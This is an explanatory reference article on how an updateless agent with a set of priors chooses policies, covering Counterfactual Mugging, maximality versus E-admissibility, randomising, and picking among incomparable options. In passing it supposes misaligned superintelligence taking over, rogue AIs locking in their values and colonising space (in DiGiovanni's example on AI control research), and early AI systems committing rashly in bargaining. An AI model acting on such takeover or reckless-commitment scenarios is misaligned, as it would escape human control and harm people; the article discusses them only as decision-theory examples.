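# How an updateless agent with imprecise priors chooses a policy

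## What does it mean to choose a policy in advance from a set of priors?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the standard account, the agent has a prior and a utility function. The prior assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, before the agent has observed anything relevant to the choice. The utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option. The agent should take an option with the highest expected utility.

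Textbook agents usually apply this recipe afresh each time a choice comes up. They observe something, revise their probabilities, and pick the act that is best by the revised ones. An updateless agent chooses among policies instead. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might find itself in, and the updateless agent judges policies from time 0, the standpoint it had before any observation. Whatever it learns afterwards, it acts on the policy that was best from there. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the expected utility of a policy σ as

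U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(σ → o) is its probability supposing that the agent implements σ. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "supposing", but on any reading the probabilities are the ones from time 0.

Choosing a policy in advance is straightforward when the prior is precise, meaning that it consists of one probability distribution. An agent that cannot justify settling on one may hold a set of distributions, and then one policy can be best under some of them while another is best under others. Evidence might resolve this conflict for an agent that updates before it has to act, but not for an updateless agent, because it always judges policies by its original priors.

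### One coin toss, two standpoints

The usual introduction to updatelessness is a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

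The agent has a choice only on tails, so there are two policies to compare, paying and refusing. From time 0, with utility counted in dollars, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, so an updateless agent pays. Once the agent has observed tails, the probability of tails is 1. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0, so an agent that updates refuses. The agent's values and Omega's offer are the same in both calculations.

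Many people find the payment absurd. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that the coin has already landed and the offer will never recur, so handing over $100 cannot raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. This is true, but the updateless agent can accept it, because its claim is about which policy was worth having before the coin landed. The two leading decision theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. According to the reference page on *updateless decision theory* at LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, agents who follow either theory refuse to pay Omega once the coin has landed, yet would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asked them beforehand.

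Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of updateless decision theory, describes the agent as a program. The program receives an input, considers each possible output, and picks the one with the highest expected utility across all the worlds it cares about. It never assigns zero probability to the branch that didn't happen. Dai's version picks an output for the input at hand, whereas the LessWrong page describes choosing the best mapping from observations to actions, which is a policy in the sense used here.

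An agent that chooses its policy in advance still responds to evidence. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls, where the program has to give a probability of red before each draw and earns a score for accuracy. The best policy from time 0 is to answer with the share of red balls still in the urn, so after one red ball the program answers 4/9, as an updating agent would. The two kinds of agent choose differently when what the agent would do in one situation affects outcomes in another, as it does when Omega predicts the agent's choices.

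### Binding oneself and being disposed

An agent that knew of Omega's game before the coin toss could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. If the coin then lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that updates will pay. In the puzzle, the agent learns of the game too late to sign such a contract.

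Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of "binding oneself". In the first, the agent has extra options, which he calls binding acts, and each leads directly to the outcome that following some plan would have produced. In the second, the agent has no extra options, only the resolve to carry out whatever it plans. Wolfgang Schwarz uses "committing" in the first sense, in which the agent's future self becomes an automaton that executes the plan.

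Meacham points out that an agent that maximises expected utility at every step gains nothing from resolving to follow a plan. The resolve makes no difference if the plan matches what the agent would choose anyway, and if the plan differs, the agent can't follow it and still maximise expected utility at that step.

The updateless agent doesn't fit either description very well. It is disposed to act on the policy that would have been best as judged from time 0, and it can work out which policy that is on the spot, without having deliberated earlier. It hasn't signed anything, and it isn't acting against its own better judgement, because its judgement after tails is the same as its judgement from time 0.

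A contract to follow a particular policy and a disposition to follow whichever policy is best from time 0 are much the same when the agent has a precise prior, but they may differ when it has a set of priors. Whoever draws up the contract has to specify a policy, whereas the disposition doesn't specify one, so the agent has no instructions if no policy is best.

### Why hold a set of distributions?

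A credal set is the set of probability distributions that represents an agent's imprecise beliefs. A precise prior might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.4, while a credal set might contain distributions that put it anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The range means that the agent's evidence and its principles for weighing evidence don't determine a single number. It doesn't imply that there is a right number in the range that the agent has yet to find.

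Often this does no harm. Suppose the agent in Nesov's puzzle doubts that the coin is fair and holds a credal set in which the probability of heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Paying then has an expected value between $1,920 and $7,980, by a calculation made for this reference, while refusing has an expected value of $0. Paying is better under every distribution in the set, and would be better for any probability of heads above 1/101.

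Still, an updateless agent's choices depend more on its prior than other agents' choices do. The essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates this with an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to finding itself in "Lizard World", where lizards reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. If the reward is big enough, the agent will turn Omega down on Earth. An updating agent would see that there are no lizards and stop considering them, but the updateless agent always includes them in its expected utility calculation. The essay also argues that real agents are still working out which prior is correct. It doesn't conclude that they should hold a credal set, but this doubt makes it harder to be comfortable with any one distribution.

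DiGiovanni (2025) argues directly for using a set of priors in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He writes about people who want to do the most good, impartially, across the whole future, and who know that they haven't thought of everything. They can list the hypotheses they are aware of and add a catch-all for the possible worlds not covered by the list. Even the listed hypotheses are coarse. "Misaligned superintelligence takes over" includes worlds where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and worlds where it leaves humans 1%. One distribution might weight these 0.8 to 0.2 and another 0.2 to 0.8. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose between the distributions, so he keeps both and computes expected values under each.

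The catch-all, which covers the possibilities someone hasn't thought of, is harder to handle. When an unwelcome possibility first occurs to them, how much more pessimistic they should become about the rest of the catch-all depends on how likely they were to think of this possibility given each way the catch-all might be filled. It's very unclear where those probabilities would come from. People also don't think of hypotheses at random. Someone with a bias towards action will tend to think of reasons why acting would help, a risk-averse person will think of reasons why it would backfire, and a good deal depends on what each of them happened to read. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way these biases lean overall is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

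His worked example is research on keeping AI systems under control. He assumes that this research could change the probability that rogue AIs lock in their values and colonise space by anywhere from −0.02 to +0.01, so it could lower or raise that probability. He admits that he made up these figures, and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accept for the sake of argument that beliefs may be imprecise. But they doubt that any reasonable credal set is wide enough to contain a distribution on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. This disagreement is about how wide the credal set should be, and it has to be argued case by case.

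The main reply is that an agent cannot decline to choose, since doing nothing also has consequences, and that whatever it does, an observer can find probabilities by which the act was best. So the agent may as well act on the probabilities that seem most reasonable, all things considered. On this view, people do this all the time in ordinary life, where there are also unforeseen possibilities. DiGiovanni grants that rough probabilities are good enough for small-scale choices, because those decisions don't depend on the exact figures. Where a decision does depend on them, he thinks a precise guess only adds arbitrariness. He would say the same of averaging the distributions in the set, because the agent has no better grounds for choosing the weights.

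The reply shows that something has to settle what the agent does, but not that it must be a probability. An observer can fit a number to an act afterwards, but that gives the agent no reason beforehand to favour that number over nearby ones. Someone whose best guess rests on real experience, even experience they can't put into words, does have such a reason, and their credal set should be narrower. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often people are in that position.

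### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems might rush to commit themselves in bargaining before thinking hard, because whoever commits first has the advantage. They work with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice plays against a predictor, which moves first and either swerves or dares (keeps driving straight). Alice sees this move before she makes her own, so her policy must specify what she does if the predictor swerves and what she does if it dares.

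The predictor comes in two types. The normal type foresees Alice's policy perfectly and makes its best response. It dares if her policy is to answer a dare with a swerve, and swerves if her policy is to answer a dare with a dare, since otherwise they would crash. The crazy type dares no matter what her policy is. This type also includes a predictor that dares by mistake or has wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. Alice knows from the start that both types are possible, but not which one she faces. (Macé and colleagues also study a version in which the crazy type occurs to Alice only midway.) Let p be the prior probability of the crazy type.

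| Alice's policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected utility at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | It swerves: 0 | It dares, and they crash: −10 | −10p |
| Swerve whenever the predictor dares | It dares: −1 | It dares: −1 | −1 |

The second policy has Alice dare if the predictor swerves, but the predictor never swerves against this policy. The two policies missing from the table can be ignored. Swerving whatever the predictor does also gets Alice −1, because both types dare against it. Swerving if the predictor swerves and daring if it dares does worse than always daring against the normal type and no better against the crazy one.

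A precise prior determines which policy is better. Always daring is better if p is below 1/10, and swerving at a dare is better if p is above it. If p is 0.05, always daring has an expected value of −0.5, against −1 for swerving, so an updateless Alice dares. Suppose she now sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she will get −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves. She still dares and crashes, for the same reason that she would pay Omega. She is following the policy that was best from time 0, which makes every normal predictor swerve but also requires her to crash into a crazy one.

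So a lot depends on p, and Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how Alice should set it. Treating the two types as equally likely would give 1/2, but they call this example unrealistic. They think it would be slightly more realistic to consider the evolutionary processes that might have shaped the other party and the mix of strategies those would produce. They also concede that a literally crazy driver may be quite unlikely, and find it more plausible that a counterpart has committed itself on grounds of fairness that Alice has never conceived of. DiGiovanni's argument was about the far future, not bargaining, but it has some force here because Alice has no track record with such counterparts and no list of the commitments they might have made. Someone who thinks bargaining partners are familiar enough will want to give her a narrower credal set, or a single number.

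Suppose, though, that Alice can only narrow p to an interval, so her credal set contains every value from 0.05 to 0.30. (The interval was chosen for this reference, and the arithmetic based on it is not a claim by Macé and colleagues.) Swerving at a dare is worth −1 whatever p is. Always daring is worth −0.5 at p = 0.05 and −3 at p = 0.30, so it is better than swerving below p = 0.10 and worse above it. The formal rules for choosing with a credal set disagree about what she should do in this case. She can't leave her response to a dare out of her policy, because a normal predictor will foresee whatever she would end up doing and move accordingly.

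## Which policies do the decision rules allow?

Alice needs a rule that accounts for every value of p from 0.05 to 0.30. Most of the literature starts from two such rules, maximality and E-admissibility. Both exclude some policies and leave the rest unranked.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, writes the rules side by side, which makes the difference between them easy to see. Let Π be the set of available policies and C the credal set, and let U_P(σ) be the expected utility of policy σ under the distribution P. Then σ is permissible

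- under maximality if (∀σ′ ∈ Π)(∃P ∈ C) U_P(σ) ≥ U_P(σ′)
- under E-admissibility if (∃P ∈ C)(∀σ′ ∈ Π) U_P(σ) ≥ U_P(σ′)

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The two conditions differ only in the order of these quantifiers. Under maximality, a policy must do at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which can differ from rival to rival. Under E-admissibility, it must do at least as well as every rival under the same distribution. Every E-admissible policy is therefore maximal, but a maximal policy need not be E-admissible. If the credal set contains only one distribution, both rules amount to maximising expected utility.

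De Bock states the rules for gambles, whose utility depends on an unknown state of the world. Alice's policies are gambles if the unknown state is the predictor's type.

Always daring is Alice's best policy at p = 0.05, and swerving at a dare is better at p = 0.30, according to the calculation made for this reference. Each is best under some distribution in her credal set, so E-admissibility and maximality allow both. The rules also allow always swerving, which is worth the same as swerving at a dare. They exclude only her fourth policy, daring when the predictor dares and swerving when it swerves, because always daring is better at every p in the set.

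If Alice could narrow p to between 0.05 and 0.09, always daring would be the only permissible policy. If she could narrow it to between 0.15 and 0.30, both rules would exclude always daring. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers it an advantage of both rules that they allow fewer options as the agent's beliefs become more definite.

Maximality compares policies under one distribution at a time, so it can exclude a policy even when the policies' ranges of expected utility overlap. In one of Troffaes's examples, a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One gamble pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and a second pays 4.1 on heads and −0.3 on tails. Their expected utilities run from 1.12 to 2.80 and from about 0.93 to 2.78, so the ranges overlap almost completely. But the first gamble is better whenever the probability of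 heads is below 0.75, which is true of every distribution in the credal set, so maximality excludes the second. A cruder rule, which Troffaes calls interval dominance, compares only the ranges and therefore excludes neither gamble.

### A policy that is never best

Troffaes also points out that maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are two options, because each option then has only one rival. With three options they can disagree. Let X be a proposition whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and let the agent choose among three policies. Policy f pays 10 if X is true and nothing otherwise, g pays 10 if X is false and nothing otherwise, and h pays 4 for certain.

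| Policy | P(X) = 0.2 | P(X) = 0.5 | P(X) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| g | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between f and g | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Leave the coin aside for the moment. Policy h is better than f when P(X) is below 0.4 and better than g when P(X) is above 0.6. Neither f nor g beats it under every distribution, so h is maximal. But whatever P(X) is, either f or g is worth at least 5. There is no distribution under which h is best, so it isn't E-admissible. (The example rescales one from Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, published in 2003.)

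Isaac Levi, the philosopher who formulated E-admissibility, thinks choosing h is a mistake. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he explains that an agent's credal set contains the distributions it has not ruled out for calculating expected utilities. An agent unsure which distribution to use may use any of them, but if an option is best under none of them, nothing in the agent's beliefs supports choosing it. Levi compares choosing such an option to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. Someone who thinks X has one correct probability can also conclude that choosing h is a mistake without knowing its value.

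Levi also complains that maximality throws away information, and he gives a good pair of cases. Suppose the probability of some hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1. One bet wins $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. Another wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. The agent may take either bet or refuse both. Betting on the hypothesis has a positive expected value if its probability is above 0.45, and betting against it does if the probability is below 0.55, so whatever the probability, at least one bet is better than refusing. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, both have a negative expected value when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, and refusing is best in that range.

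E-admissibility excludes refusing at the better stakes and allows it at the worse ones. Maximality allows all three options in both cases, because it excludes an option only when another is better under every distribution in the credal set, and no option here meets that condition. It ignores how large an option's advantage is and which distributions give it that advantage.

The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley are among those who accept maximality. One consideration in its favour is that it satisfies a consistency condition Sen labels γ, which E-admissibility violates. Under γ, an option that is permissible on each of several menus must also be permissible on the menu that combines them. E-admissibility allows h when only f and h are available and when only g and h are available, but forbids h when all three are available.

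Levi isn't troubled by such failures, because he thinks we should expect them when options are incomparable. The example gives his view some support. The agent may choose h over f because P(X) might be below 0.4, and h over g because P(X) might be above 0.6, but no single distribution satisfies both conditions. Still, a defender of maximality can ask what the agent should have chosen instead of h. It can't be f or g, because each is worse than h under some of the distributions, and it is odd to call a choice impermissible when no available alternative is better under all of them.

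De Bock shows that each rule follows from its own set of conditions on how an agent chooses, so neither is arbitrary. But the conditions don't show which rule to prefer, and someone who finds γ compelling will weigh those conditions differently from Levi.

### What a coin toss can settle

The dispute over h looks less important if the agent can toss a coin. Choosing f on heads and g on tails is worth 5 under every distribution, as the last row of the table shows. That beats h under all of them, so maximality now excludes h too. In Troffaes's coin example, maximality allows an option that pays 2.35 for certain, although it is never best. Mixing two of the other options, with weights of 20% and 80%, gives an expected 2.40 however that example's coin lands.

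Schervish and colleagues discuss a theorem of Walley's that generalizes this result. The two rules allow the same options if the credal set is convex and closed and the agent can choose any mixture of its options. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it contains its own limits. For example, the range from 0.2 to 0.8 is closed if it includes 0.2 and 0.8. Schervish and colleagues also assume finitely many states, precise utilities, and payoffs that stay within fixed bounds.

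Their own proof is geometrical, but von Neumann's minimax theorem offers a quicker way to see why the result holds. Suppose h is best under no distribution in the credal set. Then for every distribution there is an option that beats h. To exclude h, maximality needs more than this, namely one option that beats h under every distribution. The minimax theorem supplies it:

min_P max_a [U_P(a) − U_P(h)] = max_a min_P [U_P(a) − U_P(h)]

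where a ranges over all mixtures and P over the credal set. If h is never best, the left side is positive. So the right side is positive as well, and some mixture beats h by a margin under every distribution. In the example both sides equal 1, the difference between 5 and 4. The theorem applies because expected utility is linear in two ways: it is a weighted average over the probabilities of the states, and the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of the options in it.

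Each condition matters. Without convexity, the two rules can disagree even if the agent can mix policies freely. Suppose the credal set contains only two values for P(X), 0.2 and 0.8, and the sure payment from h is raised to 6. Policy g is better than h at one value and f is better than h at the other, so h is never best. But no mixture of f and g beats h at both values, because it would have to choose f with a probability below 1/3 and also above 2/3. Policy h is therefore maximal but not E-admissible (the calculation was made for this reference). If the credal set included the probabilities in between, h would be best at P(X) = 0.5 and both rules would allow it.

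Levi requires credal sets to be convex. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) drop this requirement, since their method infers an agent's credal set from the options the agent rejects, and that set is sometimes not convex.

The need for a closed set is more of a technicality. Schervish and colleagues prove that an open credal set also works if the agent's options are the mixtures of a finite list, but they construct a convex set, including only part of its boundary, for which E-admissibility and maximality disagree. One option is never best under any distribution in the set, yet no mixture of the others beats it under every distribution, so maximality allows it and E-admissibility does not. If a single missing distribution is added, the option ties for best under that distribution, and E-admissibility then allows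 it too.

Levi and Walley disagree about how often agents can mix their options. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that they can. Levi thinks they usually can't, and objects that if all mixtures were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. An agent that chooses policies can mix more easily than one that chooses single acts, because it can use irrelevant observations to randomise. For example, its policy might be to do one thing if the next car is red and another if it is blue. If it has definite probabilities for the colours, and the colours have no connection with anything it cares about, its list of policies already contains mixtures.

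### Predictors that respond to the mixing

The proof that the two rules agree depends on the value of a mixture of policies being the weighted average of the values of those policies. This may not hold when someone predicts what the agent will do, because the predictor may respond to the mixing itself. Updateless agents are of most interest in such cases.

Suppose that in the choice among f, g and h, a predictor cancels the payments from f and g if it foresees that the agent will decide by a coin toss. Every mixture of f and g is then worth 0. No option beats h under every distribution, so h is maximal but still not E-admissible. The coin therefore doesn't resolve the original dispute over whether the agent may choose h.

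A predictor's response can also make mixing far better than an average would suggest. Let Alice answer a dare by daring with probability 1/5 and swerving otherwise, and suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror hers. (These assumptions and the figures that follow were made for this reference.) If the normal predictor foresees how her randomising will come out, it dares when she is going to swerve and swerves when she is going to dare. Her mixed policy is then worth the weighted average of always daring and swerving at a dare:

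1/5 × (−10p) + 4/5 × (−1) = −2p − 0.8

This value runs from −0.9 at p = 0.05 to −1.4 at p = 0.30. But suppose the normal predictor foresees only the odds. If it dares, it has a 1/5 chance of a crash, in which it loses 10, so its expected loss is 2. If it swerves, it loses only 1. So it swerves, and Alice gets 0 against it. Against the crazy type she gets 1/5 × (−10) + 4/5 × (−1) = −2.8. The mixed policy is then worth −2.8p, which runs from −0.14 to −0.84. At every p in her credal set, this is better than always daring (−10p) and better than swerving at a dare (−1), so both rules would exclude those two policies.

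Alice therefore faces two policies, with neither rule settling which to choose, only if she can't randomise or the predictor foresees what she will actually do. Macé and colleagues stipulate that the normal type foresees her policy perfectly. If that includes the outcome of any coin she might toss, her predicament remains.

### Comparing whole policies

Alice has four policies because she could face two situations and has two actions in each. In general, an agent with k actions in each of n situations has kⁿ policies. With two actions, ten situations give 1,024 policies and twenty give just over a million. Each yes-or-no observation an agent makes before it acts can double the number of situations, so five observations can produce 32. With two actions in each, the agent has 2³² policies, or about 4.3 billion.

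Checking every policy soon becomes impractical as the number of situations grows. By Troffaes's count, maximality takes N² − N comparisons for N options, each of which requires minimizing a difference in expected utility over the credal set. Ten situations require about a million comparisons, and twenty require about a trillion. E-admissibility takes N linear programs, one per option, to check whether some distribution in the credal set makes that option best.

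Having so many policies does not necessarily make the permissible set large. Adding policies gives the agent more candidates, but it can also exclude policies that were permissible before. It can never bring back a policy that the rule has excluded, because under either rule an option that is permissible on a large menu is also permissible on any smaller menu that includes it.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) suggest in *Winning isn't enough* that an agent with imprecise probabilities could use a rule they call Dynamic Strong Maximality to find out which plans are permissible, and then pick one. In the comments, a reader whom others call Lukas questioned how much such a rule would permit. People who are clueless about the long-term future often conclude that every action is permissible as far as the long term goes. Lukas thought it would be much harder to show that every plan is permissible,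 and gave an example.

Lukas's friend is about to donate $1,000 to AI alignment research. If Lukas says this is a good idea, the friend will give $2,000, and if he says it is a bad idea, the friend will give nothing. Lukas can look into the question first. He has a 50% chance of finding a consideration that makes the donation look very slightly better and a 50% chance of finding one that makes it look very slightly worse. Neither would come close to settling whether alignment research does good on balance.

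As an example with numbers chosen for this reference, let v be the expected value of each $1,000 that the friend gives, and let the credal set contain every v from −10 to 10. A positive finding raises v by 1 and a negative finding lowers it by 1. Lukas can say one of three things in each of two situations, so he has nine policies.

| After a positive finding | After a negative finding | Expected value at time 0 | Permissible? |
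|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | "Good" | 2v | Yes |
| "Good" | Silence | 1.5v + 0.5 | Yes |
| "Good" | "Bad" | v + 1 | Yes |
| Silence | "Bad" | 0.5v + 0.5 | Yes |
| "Bad" | "Bad" | 0 | Yes |
| Silence | "Good" | 1.5v − 0.5 | No |
| Silence | Silence | v | No |
| "Bad" | "Good" | v − 1 | No |
| "Bad" | Silence | 0.5v − 0.5 | No |

If Lukas judged each act only when the time came to speak, the value of $1,000 would range from −9 to 11 after a positive finding and from −11 to 9 after a negative one. Both ranges extend well above and well below zero, so all three things he could say would be permissible each time, and he could end up following any of the nine policies. Comparing whole policies excludes four of them under both maximality and E-admissibility.

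One of the four policies is to say nothing, regardless of what he finds. It is worth v, and following the evidence is worth v + 1. The friend gives $1,000 on average under both policies, so Lukas's enormous uncertainty about v cancels out when he compares them. Compared with saying nothing, following the evidence moves money from the case where he finds something negative to the case where he finds something positive.

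The example depends on Lukas having definite odds for what he will find. A follow-up comment points out that the odds need not be even, since the amounts could be adjusted to keep the average donation at $1,000, but that this no longer works if the odds are imprecise. Suppose the chance of a positive finding may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the friend gives only $800 on average if Lukas follows the evidence. If each $1,000 is worth 11 after a positive finding and 9 after a negative one, following the evidence is worth 2 × 0.4 × 11 = 8.8, while constant silence is worth 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.8. No other policy beats silence under every distribution either, so maximality allows it again. E-admissibility still excludes it as long as every distribution in the credal set makes the donation worth more after a positive finding than after a negative one, because silence could only be best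 if the donation were worth exactly nothing after both.

Another limit, which Lukas himself saw, is that his argument works only if people know whether a consideration counts for or against the donation. Someone who can't tell has no evidence to follow.

The main reply in the thread was about side effects. Even granting that doing the research and following it is better than doing the research and saying nothing, Lukas could skip the research and spend the time on something else. Research has many consequences besides the advice it leads to, and if he is clueless about those, he can't compare researching with not researching. The same goes for the donation. A finding about one of its effects doesn't help much unless it also covers all of its effects taken together. Lukas accepted that side effects from the research could be decisive, and wasn't sure how to analyse them.

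This is a serious objection to using the example as a guide to real decisions, since almost all real research has side effects, but it doesn't affect the comparison between policies that involve the same research. A later commenter removed the side effects by supposing that the research consists of looking up a new report's verdict, which takes five seconds, and that any effects of those five seconds cancel out. Looking up the report and saying nothing is then exactly as good as not looking it up, and following the report is better than both.

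The commenter thought this was a contradiction, because following the report was supposed to be incomparable with saying nothing. They withdrew the claim when challenged. The two policies Lukas can't compare are recommending the donation and advising against it, in each case whatever the report says. In the table these are worth 2v and 0, and both are still permissible after the other comparisons are made.

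## Are the remaining policies tied, and may the agent simply pick one?

When Alice's credal set runs from p = 0.05 to p = 0.30, both decision rules let her either always dare or swerve at a dare. These two policies aren't tied, so if she may pick either, the reason must be something other than a tie.

Tied options are equally good. Elson's example is a supermarket's cans of one brand of beans, many of which are likely tied for best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) calls two options incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other.

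A small improvement to one option, which philosophers call a mild sweetening, helps distinguish a tie from incomparability. If two cans are tied and the shop takes a penny off one, a shopper who cares about money at all should take the cheaper can. If two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one may still not make it better than the other.

Suppose someone pays Alice a bonus worth 0.1 for swerving when the predictor dares, so that swerving is worth −0.9 instead of −1. (All figures about Alice in this section are calculations made for this reference.) Always daring is still worth −0.5 at p = 0.05 and −3 at p = 0.30. Always daring is better than swerving when p is below 0.09 and worse when p is above it, so both policies are still permissible. Swerving would be better at every p in the set only if the bonus exceeded 0.5. Always daring would be better at every p only if Alice instead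 faced a fine of more than 2 for swerving.

The same game contains a real tie, between swerving only at a dare and always swerving. Both are worth −1 at every p, because they differ only in what Alice does if the predictor swerves, and it never swerves against either. Any bonus for one policy, such as 0.001 for always swerving, makes that policy better under every distribution, so both rules exclude the other policy. Swerving only at a dare would be better if every distribution gave even a small chance that the predictor swerves by mistake, because Alice does better by daring when it swerves.

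Treating incomparable policies as tied leads to a contradiction. If always daring were exactly as good as swerving for −1 and as swerving for −0.9, then swerving for −1 would be exactly as good as swerving for −0.9.

### Picking

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser published a paper on what people do when they have no reason to prefer one option over another. By the definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their selection among options is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". They pick when they have no such preference and take an option anyway. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. He argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing, but is just as desirable in the right circumstances.

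The shopper has a good reason to take a can but no reason to choose one can over another. *Winning isn't enough* treats permissible plans in much the same way, though it adds that the agent could use a further principle to pick among them.

However, the reasoning about cans doesn't automatically apply to policies. A shopper who picks among tied cans gets one as good as any left on the shelf. Alice can't say that her policy is as good as the others, because whichever one she picks is a mistake under some distribution she takes seriously.

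### Identifying with one distribution

In *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), Sarah Moss offers a way for Alice to have a reason after all. Drawing an analogy with moral dilemmas, she proposes that an agent can come to identify with one distribution in its credal set. Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) explains that, on this view, the agent then maximises expected utility by that distribution alone. The agent may later identify with another, but only rarely and never as a strategy.

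If Alice identifies with p = 0.07, she has a reason to always dare, since this is worth −0.7 against −1 for swerving. If she identifies with p = 0.2, she has a reason to swerve. But her evidence doesn't determine which to identify with, so she is still choosing arbitrarily, now among distributions instead of policies.

Lennertz (2022) considers a rule under which a person always acts on one particular distribution in the set, and asks in what sense that distribution isn't just what the person believes. Moss can answer that her agents are free to change which distribution they identify with, but in a single decision this freedom doesn't affect what they do.

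Bradley objects that Moss's agents can't have a pattern of preferences that many people find reasonable. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People may prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue", because they know the odds for red and "not red". No single distribution supports both preferences. If the chance of blue is exactly 1/3, the bets in each pair are tied, so an agent that identifies with this value might happen to choose red and "not red". Bradley replies that if the prize for blue goes up slightly, this agent has to switch to blue, whereas someone who dislikes unknown odds would stay with red.

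The objection has less force against an agent that judges whole policies. In Bradley's version the agent makes both bets before learning anything, and each bet pays 1 and depends on its own draw from the full urn. Betting on red and then on "not red" is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Betting on blue and then on "not blue" is worth b + (1 − b) = 1, where b is the chance of blue. The unknown odds cancel out. With the larger prize for blue, the second pair is worth slightly more than 1 unless b is zero, so an agent that looks at both bets together has little reason to insist on red. (This comparison was made for this reference.)

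### Alpha, Omega and the broker

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory of arbitrary choice for cases where there is no fact of the matter. In his example, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers him an investment that costs him about $100 now and pays Omega thousands.

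| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 and rejecting would be worth −40, so he should invest. But whether he survives is indeterminate, so he has no odds to use. Williams represents Alpha's state of mind by a set of distributions, one for each acceptable way of settling who Omega is. Williams starts from Caprice, another name for E-admissibility, which permits Alpha to invest or reject.

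Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, which says the agent should pick at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of ways of settling the matter that favour it. He wants a theory on which duplicates of Alpha would act differently from one another, and Caprice alone would let them all invest. He says that he is modelling such behaviour, not proving that it is the right response.

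Alice would have trouble setting the odds that Randomize requires. If she weighted the values of p evenly, she would dare with probability 1/5, because a fifth of her interval lies below 0.10. But if she had grounds for weighting them evenly, she could average them to get p = 0.175 and swerve. She holds a credal set because she has no such grounds. Picking doesn't require any particular odds, so she doesn't need Randomize.

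Picking at random also differs from deciding to toss a coin. Williams points out that tossing a coin between two equally good cupcakes is worth exactly as much as taking either one. For Alpha, though, tossing a coin can be forbidden. Suppose the broker offers an inducement worth 1 to let a fair coin decide. Tossing the coin is then worth 56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if he isn't. Investing is better in the first case and rejecting is better in the second, so Caprice forbids the toss.

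This verdict depends on the set not being convex. If the set also contained a distribution that gave Alpha a 0.1 probability of surviving, tossing the coin would be permissible, because under that distribution it would be worth −79, while investing and rejecting would each be worth −80 (calculated for this reference). Alice's set is convex, and she may toss her coin if the predictor foresees how it will land, because at p = 0.10 tossing the coin, always daring and swerving at a dare are all worth −1.

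Williams gives a modest defence of arbitrary choice. On the version he finds most attractive, it is indeterminate what rationality requires of Alpha. Anyone who calls Alpha irrational for investing must assume that Omega is someone else, and they have no better grounds for this than Alpha has for assuming the opposite. Williams calls this "immunity from neutral rational criticism" and compares it to decriminalising an act without making it legal. In acting, Alpha makes up his mind and forms a new belief that he knows is groundless. Williams also describes a less committal version in which Alpha's beliefs don't change and he only keeps track of which distributions his acts have agreed with.

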